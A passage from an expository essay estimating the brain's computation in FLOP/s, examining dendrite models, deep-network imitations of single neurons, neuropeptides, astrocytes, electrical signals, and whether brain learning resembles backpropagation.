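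A bigger problem is that the argument compares dendrites with a model that performs 1,000 additions at every step. An estimate that counts spikes includes far fewer additions. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives each millisecond, and adding it takes one FLOP. If the cell has 100 branches and the program recalculates a 10-FLOP function for each of them every millisecond, the dendrites take about 1,000 FLOP for every FLOP used to add inputs. The ratio is this large because the estimate includes so few additions, not because the dendrites are more complicated.

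A program could avoid some of this work by recalculating a branch only when a spike reaches it. But NMDA currents last for tens of milliseconds, so the branch keeps changing after the spike. Paul Christiano suggested collecting inputs over several steps and then calculating the resulting output spikes together. Carlsmith accepts that this could reduce the compute needed but doesn't estimate by how much.

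A real cell also doesn't necessarily have 100 independent branches. Shapira and colleagues cite a modelling study by Eyal and colleagues (2018), in which about 25 separate NMDA spikes could occur at once in a human pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, compared with 14 in a rat's. At 11 FLOP each per millisecond, 25 branches require 275,000 FLOP/s per neuron. With the brain's neuron count rounded to 10¹¹, the total is about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is still within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

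### Neuron models from cheap to expensive

Carlsmith scaled several neuron models up to 10¹¹ neurons to see how total compute depends on the level of detail. Of the models for which he gives more than a very loose figure, the one that needs the most compute comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London's *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (preprint 2020, published in *Neuron* in 2021). They trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cell.

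| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a common function in artificial units | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ | Spikes, memory of earlier inputs, dendrites |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ | Individual ion channels, dendrites |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ | Dendrites |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10⁷ | 1 ms | 2 × 10²¹ | Anything missing from the simulation it imitates |
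| The detailed simulation itself | perhaps 10¹⁰ | 1 ms | perhaps 10²⁴ | Learning and much of the cell's chemistry |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model uses differential equations to describe how ion channels open and close, but it gives the whole cell a single voltage. Izhikevich reduced this kind of behaviour to two equations. He argues that his model can still reproduce the main firing patterns of cortical cells, including the tendency of many to fire rapidly when a stimulus begins and then slow down.

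The first three models span Carlsmith's entire range, and none of them includes dendrites. He thinks even a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron is more than the brain's tasks require, partly because simpler models have predicted spikes fairly well. But in many of those experiments, researchers injected current directly into the cell body. A 2012 review by Naud and Gerstner found that simple models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells in such tests. These results are weak evidence about dendrites because the current never passed through them. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in how much compute it takes to determine when neurons fire.

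The length of a simulation's time step can matter as much as the choice of equations. Hansel and colleagues reported in 1998 that large networks of very simple neurons may need steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to synchronise correctly under standard numerical methods. Steps that short would take 1,000 times as much computation as one-millisecond steps. But Chris Eliasmith, who builds simulated networks that recognise numbers and predict sequences, generally uses one-millisecond steps.

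### A deep network for one cell

Beniaguev and colleagues started with a simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, in the area that processes touch. The simulation included the cell's three-dimensional shape, the ion channels in its dendrites, and AMPA, NMDA and inhibitory synapses spread evenly over the dendrites. They fed it random patterns of spikes through 1,278 inputs and recorded its output. They then trained artificial networks on the same inputs to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

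Ordinary networks failed, even deep and wide ones. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights at each moment to a window of the recent past, succeeded. It needed seven layers, each with 128 channels (the units that process the window), and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variance in voltage.

The researchers measured spike prediction by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random millisecond without one. The seven-layer network reached 0.9911, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

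Without NMDA currents in the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the cell. The NMDA receptors, which are voltage-dependent, were therefore the main reason the full cell required a deep network.

ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, an article from the researchers' institute in Jerusalem, summarises the published result as 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons" for one cortical neuron. Seven layers of 128 channels make 896, near the top of that range. But this understates the arithmetic, because each channel looks at many inputs over many moments. Carlsmith estimated the number of multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition) per millisecond, and the study's lead author told him that the calculation looked about right:

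first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 ms × 128 channels = 5.7 million

other six layers: 6 × 128 channels × 35 ms × 128 channels = 3.4 million

The total is roughly 10⁷ multiply-adds per millisecond, or 10¹⁰ per second. Each multiply-add counts as two FLOP, so one cell requires 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and 10¹¹ cells require 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is the combined peak speed of about two million H100 chips, and 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

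Depth is a poor guide to how much computation the network needs, because the first layer accounts for more than 60 per cent of the multiply-adds. A one-layer network with the same 35-millisecond input window would reduce the total by less than 40 per cent. Much of the 2 × 10²¹ therefore comes from the way this kind of network handles time.

### The same cell with a thousandth of the arithmetic

Beniaguev and colleagues also applied their method to an integrate-and-fire neuron, whose compute requirements we know. It adds up its inputs, lets its voltage leak away, and resets after each spike. A network with one hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. But that unit had a separate weight for each of 100 synapses at each of the 80 preceding milliseconds, so it needed 8,000 multiply-adds, or 16,000 FLOP, per millisecond.

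A program that runs an integrate-and-fire neuron directly needs about 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, according to the figures Carlsmith quotes, plus one addition for each spike that arrives. Even if all 100 synapses received a spike every millisecond, the total would be only about 110 FLOP. The artificial network that imitated this neuron used more than 100 times as many.

The network needed so much computation because it had no memory and had to reprocess the recent past at every step. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model that keeps a summary of the past instead. This ELM neuron has a set of memory values that fade at different rates. At each step, a small network updates these values based on their current state and the new inputs, and a weighted sum of the updated values gives the voltage and the probability of a spike. A version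 called Branch-ELM first sums the inputs within 45 artificial branches.

Spieler and colleagues trained their models on the same simulated cell. Following Beniaguev and colleagues, they treated an AUC of 0.991 as good enough. The final column below is calculated by assuming that a model uses each parameter once per millisecond and that each use takes two FLOP.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
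|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Small Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ELM | 53,000 | above 0.991 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10²¹ |

The small Branch-ELM predicts the neuron's spikes with less than a thousandth of the deep network's parameters. It is only about four times as large as the integrate-and-fire model, which has no dendrites and predicts the spikes much less well. When both models do their arithmetic at every step, dendrites therefore increase the compute by less than the factor of 11 that the tree argument allows.

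The structure of the Branch-ELM also fits that argument. Simply adding the inputs within each branch was enough, but accuracy fell when the researchers mixed up which inputs belonged to which branch. In the related ELM model, accuracy also fell when they removed the non-linear layer that combines the inputs.

The estimate falls further if the program uses a synapse's weight only when a spike arrives. Inputs to this model all fade at the same rate, so the program can keep one running total for each branch. At every step, it then mainly has to run the small network, which takes about 2,250 multiply-adds in the 5,329-parameter version. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is one 4,000th of the 2 × 10²¹ figure but still five times the top of Carlsmith's range.

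Even the lower figure assumes that every neuron is as complicated as a layer 5 pyramidal cell. Only about 16 billion neurons are in the cortex, according to Shapira and colleagues, and most of the others are small cells in the cerebellum with few inputs. If cortical cells do most of the computation, the total is about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is back within the range. But some real neurons have many more inputs than the 1,278 in the simulation, which would raise the figure.

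None of these models has been tested against a living cell. Researchers can't yet measure the full pattern of inputs to a neuron's dendrites in a working brain, so they don't know how accurate the detailed simulation is, or how often natural inputs trigger the effects that make the simulation hard to imitate. Real cells may be more complicated than the simulation, but they may also behave more simply most of the time, as the results of Ujfalussy and colleagues suggest.

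It is also uncertain how accurate the model needs to be. Raising the AUC from 0.91 to 0.99 roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The extra accuracy may matter if the rest of the brain responds to the exact timing of each spike. If it responds mainly to firing rates, as Carlsmith suspects is often the case, a smaller model may be good enough.

### Are human neurons more expensive?

Human neurons seem harder to imitate than rat neurons. In a 2024 study described by Shapira and colleagues, Aizenbud and colleagues trained temporal convolutional networks to imitate detailed models of both. At every depth they tried, networks with 128 units per layer predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. Human cells have larger dendritic trees, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage.

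This shows that human cells are more complicated, but not how much more compute they need. Aizenbud and colleagues used the same type of network as Beniaguev and colleagues, and the ELM results show how much compute that type can waste. The number of independent compartments, which rises from 14 in the rat cell to 25 in the human one, gives a rough idea of the difference. Even if the arithmetic grew with the square of that number, a human cell would need only about three times as much compute as a rat cell.

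The finding may not apply to the whole brain either. The review focuses on large pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, and according to the review, it is still uncertain whether NMDA spikes occur in all human neurons. Segev and London co-wrote both the review and the original deep-network study, so the review isn't fully independent support for high estimates.

### Predicting a cell and replacing it

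A model that predicts everything a neuron does may use much more computation than the neuron contributes to the brain. Carlsmith points out that people need supercomputers to predict hurricanes, but a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. A replacement for a neuron needs to reproduce only the effects that matter to the rest of the brain.

Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions by reacting to objects that grow larger in their field of view. Researchers think the ion channels in its dendrites and cell body carry out a few mathematical operations, such as logarithms, addition and multiplication. A detailed simulation would calculate the currents in every part of the cell, while a program that computed the formula directly might need only a handful of operations. But neuroscientists rarely know the formula. For most neurons, they don't know what the task is, so they can't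 check whether a simplified model still does it.

Some of Carlsmith's experts argued that a neuron's task must be fairly simple because so little information passes through it. His rough calculation is that a neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second and send out perhaps 10. But a small amount of data can require a lot of computation. RSA-240 is a number about 800 bits long, and finding its two prime factors took about 900 years of processor time. Neurons probably don't solve problems like this, so the argument may be right in practice, but it doesn't give an upper limit in FLOP/s.

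Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test: teaching a layer 5 neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that the cell's complexity is useful for computation. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

Single ELM neurons can do tasks of this kind. One with about 100,000 parameters judged whether a path connected two dots in an image with 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But that model was more than ten times as large as the one that matched the simulated cell, and Spieler and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from it about what biological neurons can learn.

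Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested whether complicated units are worth the parameters they use in a network. They connected many ELM neurons and gave each network a fixed number of parameters, which could go towards more neurons, more complicated neurons or more connections. The networks then had to add spoken digits or predict the next character in text from Wikipedia.

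Networks whose neurons had intermediate complexity did best. If a neuron's internal complexity were useless, the best networks would have had as many of the simplest neurons as possible. Quadrupling the number of parameters allowed for the text task changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25. Intermediate complexity was also best when the number of FLOP was fixed instead of the number of parameters.

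The best designs have about as many memory values per neuron as the earlier ELM needed to match the simulated cortical cell, which was between 10 and 20. This is only weak evidence that the cell's complexity is useful, because the optimum shifts with the budget and the brain is vastly larger than these networks. The experiment also gives no reason to multiply a brain estimate by all the compute needed to imitate each cell. Under a fixed budget, a network with more complex neurons must have fewer of them, and beyond a certain point it performs worse.

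## Which brain signals does the mapping leave out?

Besides sending spikes through chemical synapses, brain cells affect one another by releasing substances that drift to many cells at once, passing current directly through pores, and creating electric fields around themselves. Some of these signals come from glia, the brain's other main type of cell alongside neurons. The table of counterparts has no row for any of these signals, and a count of spikes at synapses doesn't include them.

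A signal can strongly affect behaviour but take little compute to model. Suppose a chemical makes a million neurons twice as sensitive to their inputs. This might greatly change the animal's behaviour, but a program could imitate it with one extra multiplication per neuron at each step, on top of the 13 FLOP an Izhikevich model already uses. Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that global signals like this may be very important to how a model works without adding much computation.

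### The case for ignoring them

Carlsmith's best guess is that these other signals do not meaningfully raise his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He compares each with spikes at synapses on three points. A slow process has less time to do anything complicated within a second. A signal that reaches a whole group of cells carries less information than a separate message to each one. If an event is rare, a program can use a lot of arithmetic for each occurrence without changing the total much. The table gives his findings on all three points.

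| Signal | Speed | Precision | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Hundreds of milliseconds to minutes | Mostly groups of cells | Very common, though some releases are rare |
| Astrocytes, a type of glial cell | About 100 milliseconds to seconds or longer | Can respond to a single synapse | 20 to 40 per cent of glia |
| Electrical synapses | A fraction of a millisecond | Two particular cells | Rarer than chemical synapses |
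| Electric fields | Uncertain, but possibly linked to slow oscillations | Groups of cells | Unknown |
| Graded signals in axons | 15 milliseconds to minutes | Particular synapses | Unknown |

Carlsmith's argument fits neuropeptides best, because they are slow, diffuse and seldom released. Electrical synapses are faster than chemical ones and just as precise, so for them the argument depends on how rare they are. Carlsmith says he relies mainly on his sense that computational neuroscientists treat all these signals as secondary. He acknowledges that this attitude might come from outdated assumptions or from the limits of experiments.

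### Chemicals that spread

Neurons regulate groups of cells with chemicals called neuromodulators, such as noradrenaline, dopamine and serotonin. Neuropeptides, such as oxytocin, are larger molecules that often have the same role. Both can spread through the fluid between cells. They mostly act on receptors that start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening an ion channel directly, so their effects start slowly and can last for many minutes.

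Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how a neuron responds to its inputs and how strong its synapses are. In a small, well-studied group of crab neurons, they determine which of many possible connections are in use, so the same wiring can produce different activity. Researchers agree that they are important to behaviour.

Neuropeptides can travel hundreds of micrometres, while an ordinary neurotransmitter crosses a gap of about 20 nanometres. In a 2008 review that Carlsmith cites, Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig called neuropeptides "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another. They estimated that a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one vesicle, or sac, of neuropeptide.

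If every synapse released one vesicle of neuropeptides per 400 spikes, a program could use 400 FLOP on each vesicle and only double the lowest estimate, which allows one FLOP per spike. It would need 40,000 FLOP per vesicle to match Carlsmith's high value of 100 FLOP per spike. However, this release rate comes from nerve endings in the pituitary gland, which release hormones into the blood, and endings elsewhere in the brain may behave differently.

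### Wireless links in a worm

The most complete evidence about neuropeptides comes from *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and a fully mapped set of synapses. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped the possible neuropeptide links between these neurons. They used laboratory tests to find which peptides activate which receptors, and gene expression data to find which neurons make each peptide and receptor. They drew a link wherever one neuron makes a peptide and another neuron within reach has a matching receptor.

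Peptide links are far more numerous than synaptic ones. About 34 per cent of all possible peptide links exist if peptides reach only neurons with fibres in the same bundle, and 44 per cent if they reach any neuron in the same region of the body, compared with 2.5 per cent for synapses. Only 1,522 pairs of neurons have both kinds of link. The map of peptide links is based on where signals could travel rather than on measurements of the signals themselves.

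A program can model such a dense network by tracking peptide concentrations instead of individual links, because peptides from many neurons mix in the same fluid. Modeling every link would take an infeasible amount of computation. A third of all possible pairs among 86 billion neurons is about 2.5 × 10²¹, or 2.5 million times the highest estimate of the brain's synapse count.

As an extreme case, suppose the human brain used 300 peptides and 300 receptors, and every neuron had all of them. With one FLOP for each peptide a neuron releases and each receptor that responds, the count is:

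8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 600 FLOP ≈ 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per update

At one update per second, this adds only 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The calculation leaves out the spread of peptides through the tissue, which would take more compute to simulate. But it assumes far too many peptides per neuron. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that neurons in the mouse cortex typically use several.

But one update per second might be too slow. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the worm. They genetically altered 113 worms so that light could activate individual neurons, then activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded calcium, a sign of activity, in the others. Of the 23,433 pairs they tested, 1,310 met their strict criteria for a connection, either direct or through other neurons.

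A simulation based on the wiring predicted the size of these responses very poorly. Its R², which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the strength and sign of the wired connections to the data improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

The researchers then tested 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and some neuromodulators. They found 53 pairs of neurons that had a connection in worms without the mutation but not in the mutants. These pairs probably communicate without synapses, and there may be many more, since the test would miss any pair that also has a working synaptic route. Their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs, and some of the peptide-dependent responses took less than a second.

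This weakens the argument from speed, at least for the worm. At 20 updates a second, the extreme case above would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But peptides travel much shorter distances in a worm, and Randi and colleagues note that a larger brain might limit their speed and reach. Their study also used immobilised worms from a strain that moves much less than normal.

Leaving out peptides doesn't fully explain why the wiring predicts so little. The mutants' responses matched the wiring somewhat better, but still poorly. The simulation also depended on assumptions about connection strengths and timing, and errors in those assumptions would have made its predictions worse even if all the worm's signals had travelled through synapses.

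### Astrocytes in behaviour and memory

Astrocytes are star-shaped glial cells with fine branches that wrap around synapses and blood vessels. Much of their work is maintenance, such as removing glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter, after neurons release it. They perform 80 to 90 per cent of the brain's glutamate uptake, according to the review *Astrocytic timekeepers and their influence on brain waste clearance in Alzheimer's disease* (2026). A program doesn't need to imitate this, because it can represent a signal by adding a number to a voltage, which leaves no glutamate to remove. But astrocytes also respond to neurotransmitters and release chemicals that affect neurons, and recent experiments link these signals to behaviour.

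*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025) studied how zebrafish larvae give up. The researchers held the fish in a gel with their tails free and projected a moving pattern that normally changed when the fish swam. When swimming no longer changed the pattern, the fish first struggled harder and then stopped swimming for tens of seconds.

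Neurons that release noradrenaline cause both phases, but the pause also requires astroglia, the fish's counterpart of astrocytes. Noradrenaline raises calcium in these cells and makes them release ATP. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine, which activates neurons that suppress swimming. When a drug blocked the calcium response, the fish still struggled but paused less. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also reduced pausing. In another test, activating the astroglia raised ATP even after a drug had silenced the neurons.

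Mammals have a similar pathway. The review *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* (2025) describes it in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Noradrenaline makes astrocytes there release ATP and adenosine, which weaken signals at nearby synapses.

In *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025) studied memory by giving mice three electric shocks in a chamber and returning some of them to it a day later. They permanently labelled astrocytes in which the gene *Fos* was active around the time of the shocks or the return, and counted the labelled cells in 677 brain regions. Each group had only four to six mice.

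The shocks alone hardly changed the number of labelled astrocytes, but returning to the chamber increased it in many regions, especially the amygdala, which is important for fear. After the shocks, astrocytes slowly made more noradrenaline receptors, which prepared them to respond when noradrenaline and signals from local neurons arrived together during recall. Interfering with the astrocytes' signals changed how stable and precise the memory was. *Beyond neurons*, a commentary by Bakr and Salama (2026), describes this as a previously unrecognised way for astrocytes to stabilise memories.

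Astrocytes may also help retrieve memories. The review *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* (2025) describes an experiment in which Williamson, Kwon and colleagues labelled the 2 to 4 per cent of hippocampal astrocytes in which learning had switched on *Fos*. Activating those cells later triggered recall even outside the original setting.

The case that astrocytes matter to behaviour is therefore stronger than when Carlsmith wrote in 2020. The new results affect his compute argument less, because the processes they describe are slow, taking seconds in the fish and up to a day in the mice. But the results count against treating astrocytes as one global signal, since only some of the cells in a region took part in each memory. *Astrocyte regulation of behavioral outputs* (2025) points out that researchers still have to work out which calcium signals make astrocytes release chemicals, and under what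 conditions.

### How much compute would astrocytes need?

Better counts put the brain's ratio of glial cells to neurons at roughly one to one, not the ten to one that many sources used to give. Carlsmith reasons that if the average glial cell needed as much compute as the average neuron, including glia would at most about double the total. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, also suggested a factor of two, and thought that existing estimates were probably wrong by far more than that.

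Energy use suggests that glia add even less. A 2012 study that Carlsmith cites estimated that a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* argues that glia would probably use more energy, or make up more of the brain's volume, if they did most of its computing. Energy use is weak evidence about FLOP/s, though, because a process that takes a cell very little energy can take many FLOP/s to simulate.

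We can also work out how complicated an astrocyte would have to be to make a difference. The brain has about 85 billion non-neuronal cells. If 20 to 40 per cent of them are astrocytes, there are 17 to 34 billion, and for their total to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would need:

10¹⁵ ÷ (3.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 30,000 FLOP/s

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 60,000 FLOP/s

That is two to five times the 13,000 FLOP/s of an Izhikevich neuron. At ten updates a second, which roughly matches the fastest calcium responses, a program could use 3,000 to 6,000 FLOP per update. A model with a single calcium level for the whole cell would need far less.

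But astrocytes can detect activity at single synapses. If a program had to update every synapse's surroundings separately, ten times a second and at one FLOP per update, the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would add 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If it could update them only when a spike arrived, it would need a few FLOP per spike, which could fit within the 100 that Carlsmith allows. The added compute therefore depends mainly on how often astrocytes need separate information about each synapse.

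A 2006 estimate that one human astrocyte affects about two million synapses, which seems to imply a much higher total, can't be typical unless many astrocytes share the same synapses. Without such sharing, even 17 billion astrocytes would require 3.4 × 10¹⁶ synapses, more than 30 times Carlsmith's highest count.

### Electrical signals besides spikes

At an electrical synapse, pores called gap junctions connect the insides of two cells, so current can flow between them in either direction. Unlike a chemical synapse, this connection transmits small voltage changes as well as spikes. In the mouse retina, a network of neurons connected this way registers the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same position, whatever the object's speed.

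A simple model multiplies the voltage difference between two connected cells by a fixed number to get the current that flows from one to the other. This takes about four FLOP, but the program must repeat it at every time step because current flows whenever the voltages differ. With one-millisecond steps, each connection uses about 4,000 FLOP/s. At that rate, 2.5 × 10¹¹ connections, or only about three per neuron, would use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

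Electrical synapses would therefore have to be at least several hundred times rarer than chemical synapses to take little compute to simulate. A program could save some of this compute by treating very tightly connected neurons as one cell, which some modellers already do.

Barak Pearlmutter, another of Carlsmith's experts, expected gap junctions to be easy to model because they are roughly linear and have no delays. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate *C. elegans*, thought the junctions could contribute to nearly chaotic behaviour in a network. Both could be right, because a single junction takes little arithmetic, but a network where small errors grow quickly may need more precision or shorter time steps to simulate.

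Neurons also affect their neighbours through the electric fields their activity creates. These influences are called ephaptic effects. In a 2019 experiment, Chiang and colleagues saw a wave of activity cross between two pieces of hippocampal tissue that they had separated. The wave couldn't have used synapses, and it stopped when they cancelled the electric field.

The electric fields around neurons typically change a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to reach its firing threshold. Even such a small change can shift the timing of spikes in a laboratory dish, but other inputs may mask this effect in a living brain. If only the average field around a group of cells matters, a program could calculate it with little compute. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2008 that a detailed model might have to divide the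 space between cells into small elements and calculate the field in each, which could take much more compute.

Axons can carry more information than the presence or absence of a spike. The height and width of spikes sometimes vary, and so can the axon's voltage before a spike arrives. Both can change how much neurotransmitter the synapse releases. Most of the studies Carlsmith looked at showed that these effects are possible in tissue outside the body, not that they are widespread in a working brain. Small voltage changes fade along the axon, which limits how far they can carry a signal.

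A program can reproduce a stronger or weaker transmitter release by scaling the spike's effect, which adds about one multiplication per spike. Modelling neurons that release transmitter continuously, as the light-sensitive cells of the eye do, takes more compute. If 1 per cent of the brain's synapses worked this way and each needed one FLOP every millisecond, they would add 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The known examples are mostly in early sensory systems and in invertebrates, so the real share may be much smaller.

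### Can slow processes add up?

Eve Marder, who studies how neuromodulators change small circuits, warned Carlsmith against separating fast and slow processes too neatly. Neuroscientists often study them separately, partly because it is hard to cover both in experiments and simulations. But in the brain, processes that take milliseconds interact with others that take minutes or years. Adam Marblestone suggested that even if processes such as neuropeptide signalling are slow, there may be so many of them that together they require a lot of compute.

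The compute needed for slow processes depends on how many quantities a program has to track and how often it updates them. Suppose each of 10¹⁵ synapses had ten slowly changing chemical levels, and each update took one FLOP. Updating them once a second would take 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range, but updating them every millisecond would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 100 times the range's upper end.

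A slow process that interacts with a fast one doesn't always need to be updated as often. If spikes gradually raise the level of a chemical, a program can count the spikes as they arrive but recalculate the level only once a second. Between updates, it can use the old level to calculate how neurons respond. This works well if the level changes little within a second, unless even a small change can suddenly switch a circuit into a different pattern of activity.

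Erik De Schutter gave Carlsmith a more general reason to expect high compute estimates, that evolution tends to add complexity rather than simplify. We might therefore expect the brain to use every kind of signal that helps it process information. This is a good reason to think many of these signals matter to behaviour, but a signal can be useful without needing frequent updates or a separate calculation for every synapse.

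## Does learning in the brain correspond to training a network?

The compute estimates so far have treated synaptic weights as fixed, but in the brain they change with experience, so a complete estimate has to include the computation needed for learning. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses to change synapses, so estimates use rules from models, mainly backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all current artificial networks.

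### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Training changes a network's weights so that its output moves closer to the right answer. A weight in an early layer affects the output only through other units, which makes it hard to determine how much it contributed to an error. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y. The hidden units use ReLU, and the output unit simply adds up what it receives. The weights into the hidden units are v₁ = 0.6 and v₂ = 0.4, and the weights out of them are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5. If x is 1, the hidden activations are 0.6 and 0.4, and the output is:

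y = 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4

Suppose the right answer is 1, so the output is 0.6 too low. Backpropagation multiplies this error by each outgoing weight to find the error of each hidden unit:

hidden unit 1: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

hidden unit 2: 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3

The full rule also multiplies by the slope of f, which is 1 here. Each weight then changes by a small learning rate, say 0.1, times the error of the unit it leads to, times the activity it carries:

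v₁ = 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.66

v₂ = 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.3) × 1 = 0.37

w₁ = 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.036

w₂ = −0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.476

With these weights, the output is 0.51. Hidden unit 2 was lowering the output, so it had to become less active while unit 1 became more active. In a deeper network, the backward step repeats layer by layer.

Running the network takes two FLOP per weight, sending the errors back takes about two more, and calculating the weight changes takes about another two. These add up to the six FLOP per weight in the rule of thumb for training compute.

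### Why a brain can't do this literally

To calculate the error of hidden unit 2, we needed the weight of −0.5 on its outgoing connection. A neuron would have to get that weight from a synapse on another cell, but chemical synapses carry signals in only one direction. A second pathway could bring the error back, though *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* explains that in basic backpropagation the backward connections must have the same weights as the forward ones. They would also have to keep matching as the forward weights changed. In 2026, *Adjoint propagation of error signal through modular recurrent neural networks* still found no conclusive evidence that brains send errors back along their forward pathways.

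Backpropagation also runs in separate phases: the network first produces an output, then holds its activations fixed while the errors travel back. But *Grand Challenge at the Frontiers of Synaptic Neuroscience* points out that a brain keeps working while it learns.

Finally, errors can be negative, and a neuron can't send a negative number of spikes. It could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, but if the average cortical neuron fires less than once a second, the receiving cell might need several seconds to detect the drop. The brain could avoid this by using separate neurons for positive and negative errors, but that would take more cells.

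### Learning without matching weights

*Brain-inspired Predictive Coding Improves the Performance of Machine Challenging Tasks* describes how Lillicrap and colleagues dealt with the first problem by sending errors back through fixed random weights, which don't have to match the forward weights.

Suppose the backward weights in the example are 0.3 and 0.8. The hidden errors become 0.18 and 0.48, and the second now has the wrong sign. The output still improves after one step, from 0.40 to 0.43, because the outgoing weights change correctly. While the output is too low, w₂ also keeps rising towards positive values, which would match the sign of its backward weight. Over many examples, the forward weights tend to line up with the random backward weights, so the errors become more useful. The method is called feedback alignment for this reason. Liao and colleagues later found that networks did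 as well or better when the backward weights had the same signs as the forward ones. All this evidence comes from artificial networks, so it shows only that exact matching isn't necessary.

Predictive coding reverses the order of learning in backpropagation, where the weights change first and new activity follows. Each layer predicts the activity of its neighbour, and error units pass on the difference between the prediction and the actual activity. When the network is given the right answer, activity throughout the network shifts to reduce these differences, and the weights then change to make the new pattern last. Song, Millidge and colleagues call this principle prospective configuration in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024).

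Some neurons seem to signal errors. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* cites responses to mismatches in humans, other primates, mice and birds, and evidence that pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex encode errors. But an animal has to notice surprises to react to them, so a mismatch response isn't necessarily a teaching signal.

Predictive coding could also take more compute to imitate. A digital program has to calculate the shift in activity over repeated passes. If it needed 20 passes before each weight update, learning from one example would take roughly 20 times as much arithmetic as running the network once.

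### Teaching signals in dendrites

Pyramidal neurons receive sensory input mostly near the cell body and feedback from other brain areas mostly at the far ends of their dendrites. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) used this separation to train simulated multilayer networks. If input and feedback arrive in different places, the neuron may not need separate phases for processing input and learning.

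The model in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* calculates the error inside the dendrite, as excitation from higher areas minus inhibition from nearby cells. The difference can be positive or negative without requiring any neuron to send a negative signal.

Until recently these were only models, partly because nobody knew what a given neuron should do during a task. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by assigning the neurons' roles themselves. They trained six mice to rotate a striped pattern to a target angle by changing the activity of two groups of four or five neurons. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards the target, and activity in the other turned it away. The researchers then compared calcium signals in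 each neuron's far dendrites with signals near its cell body.

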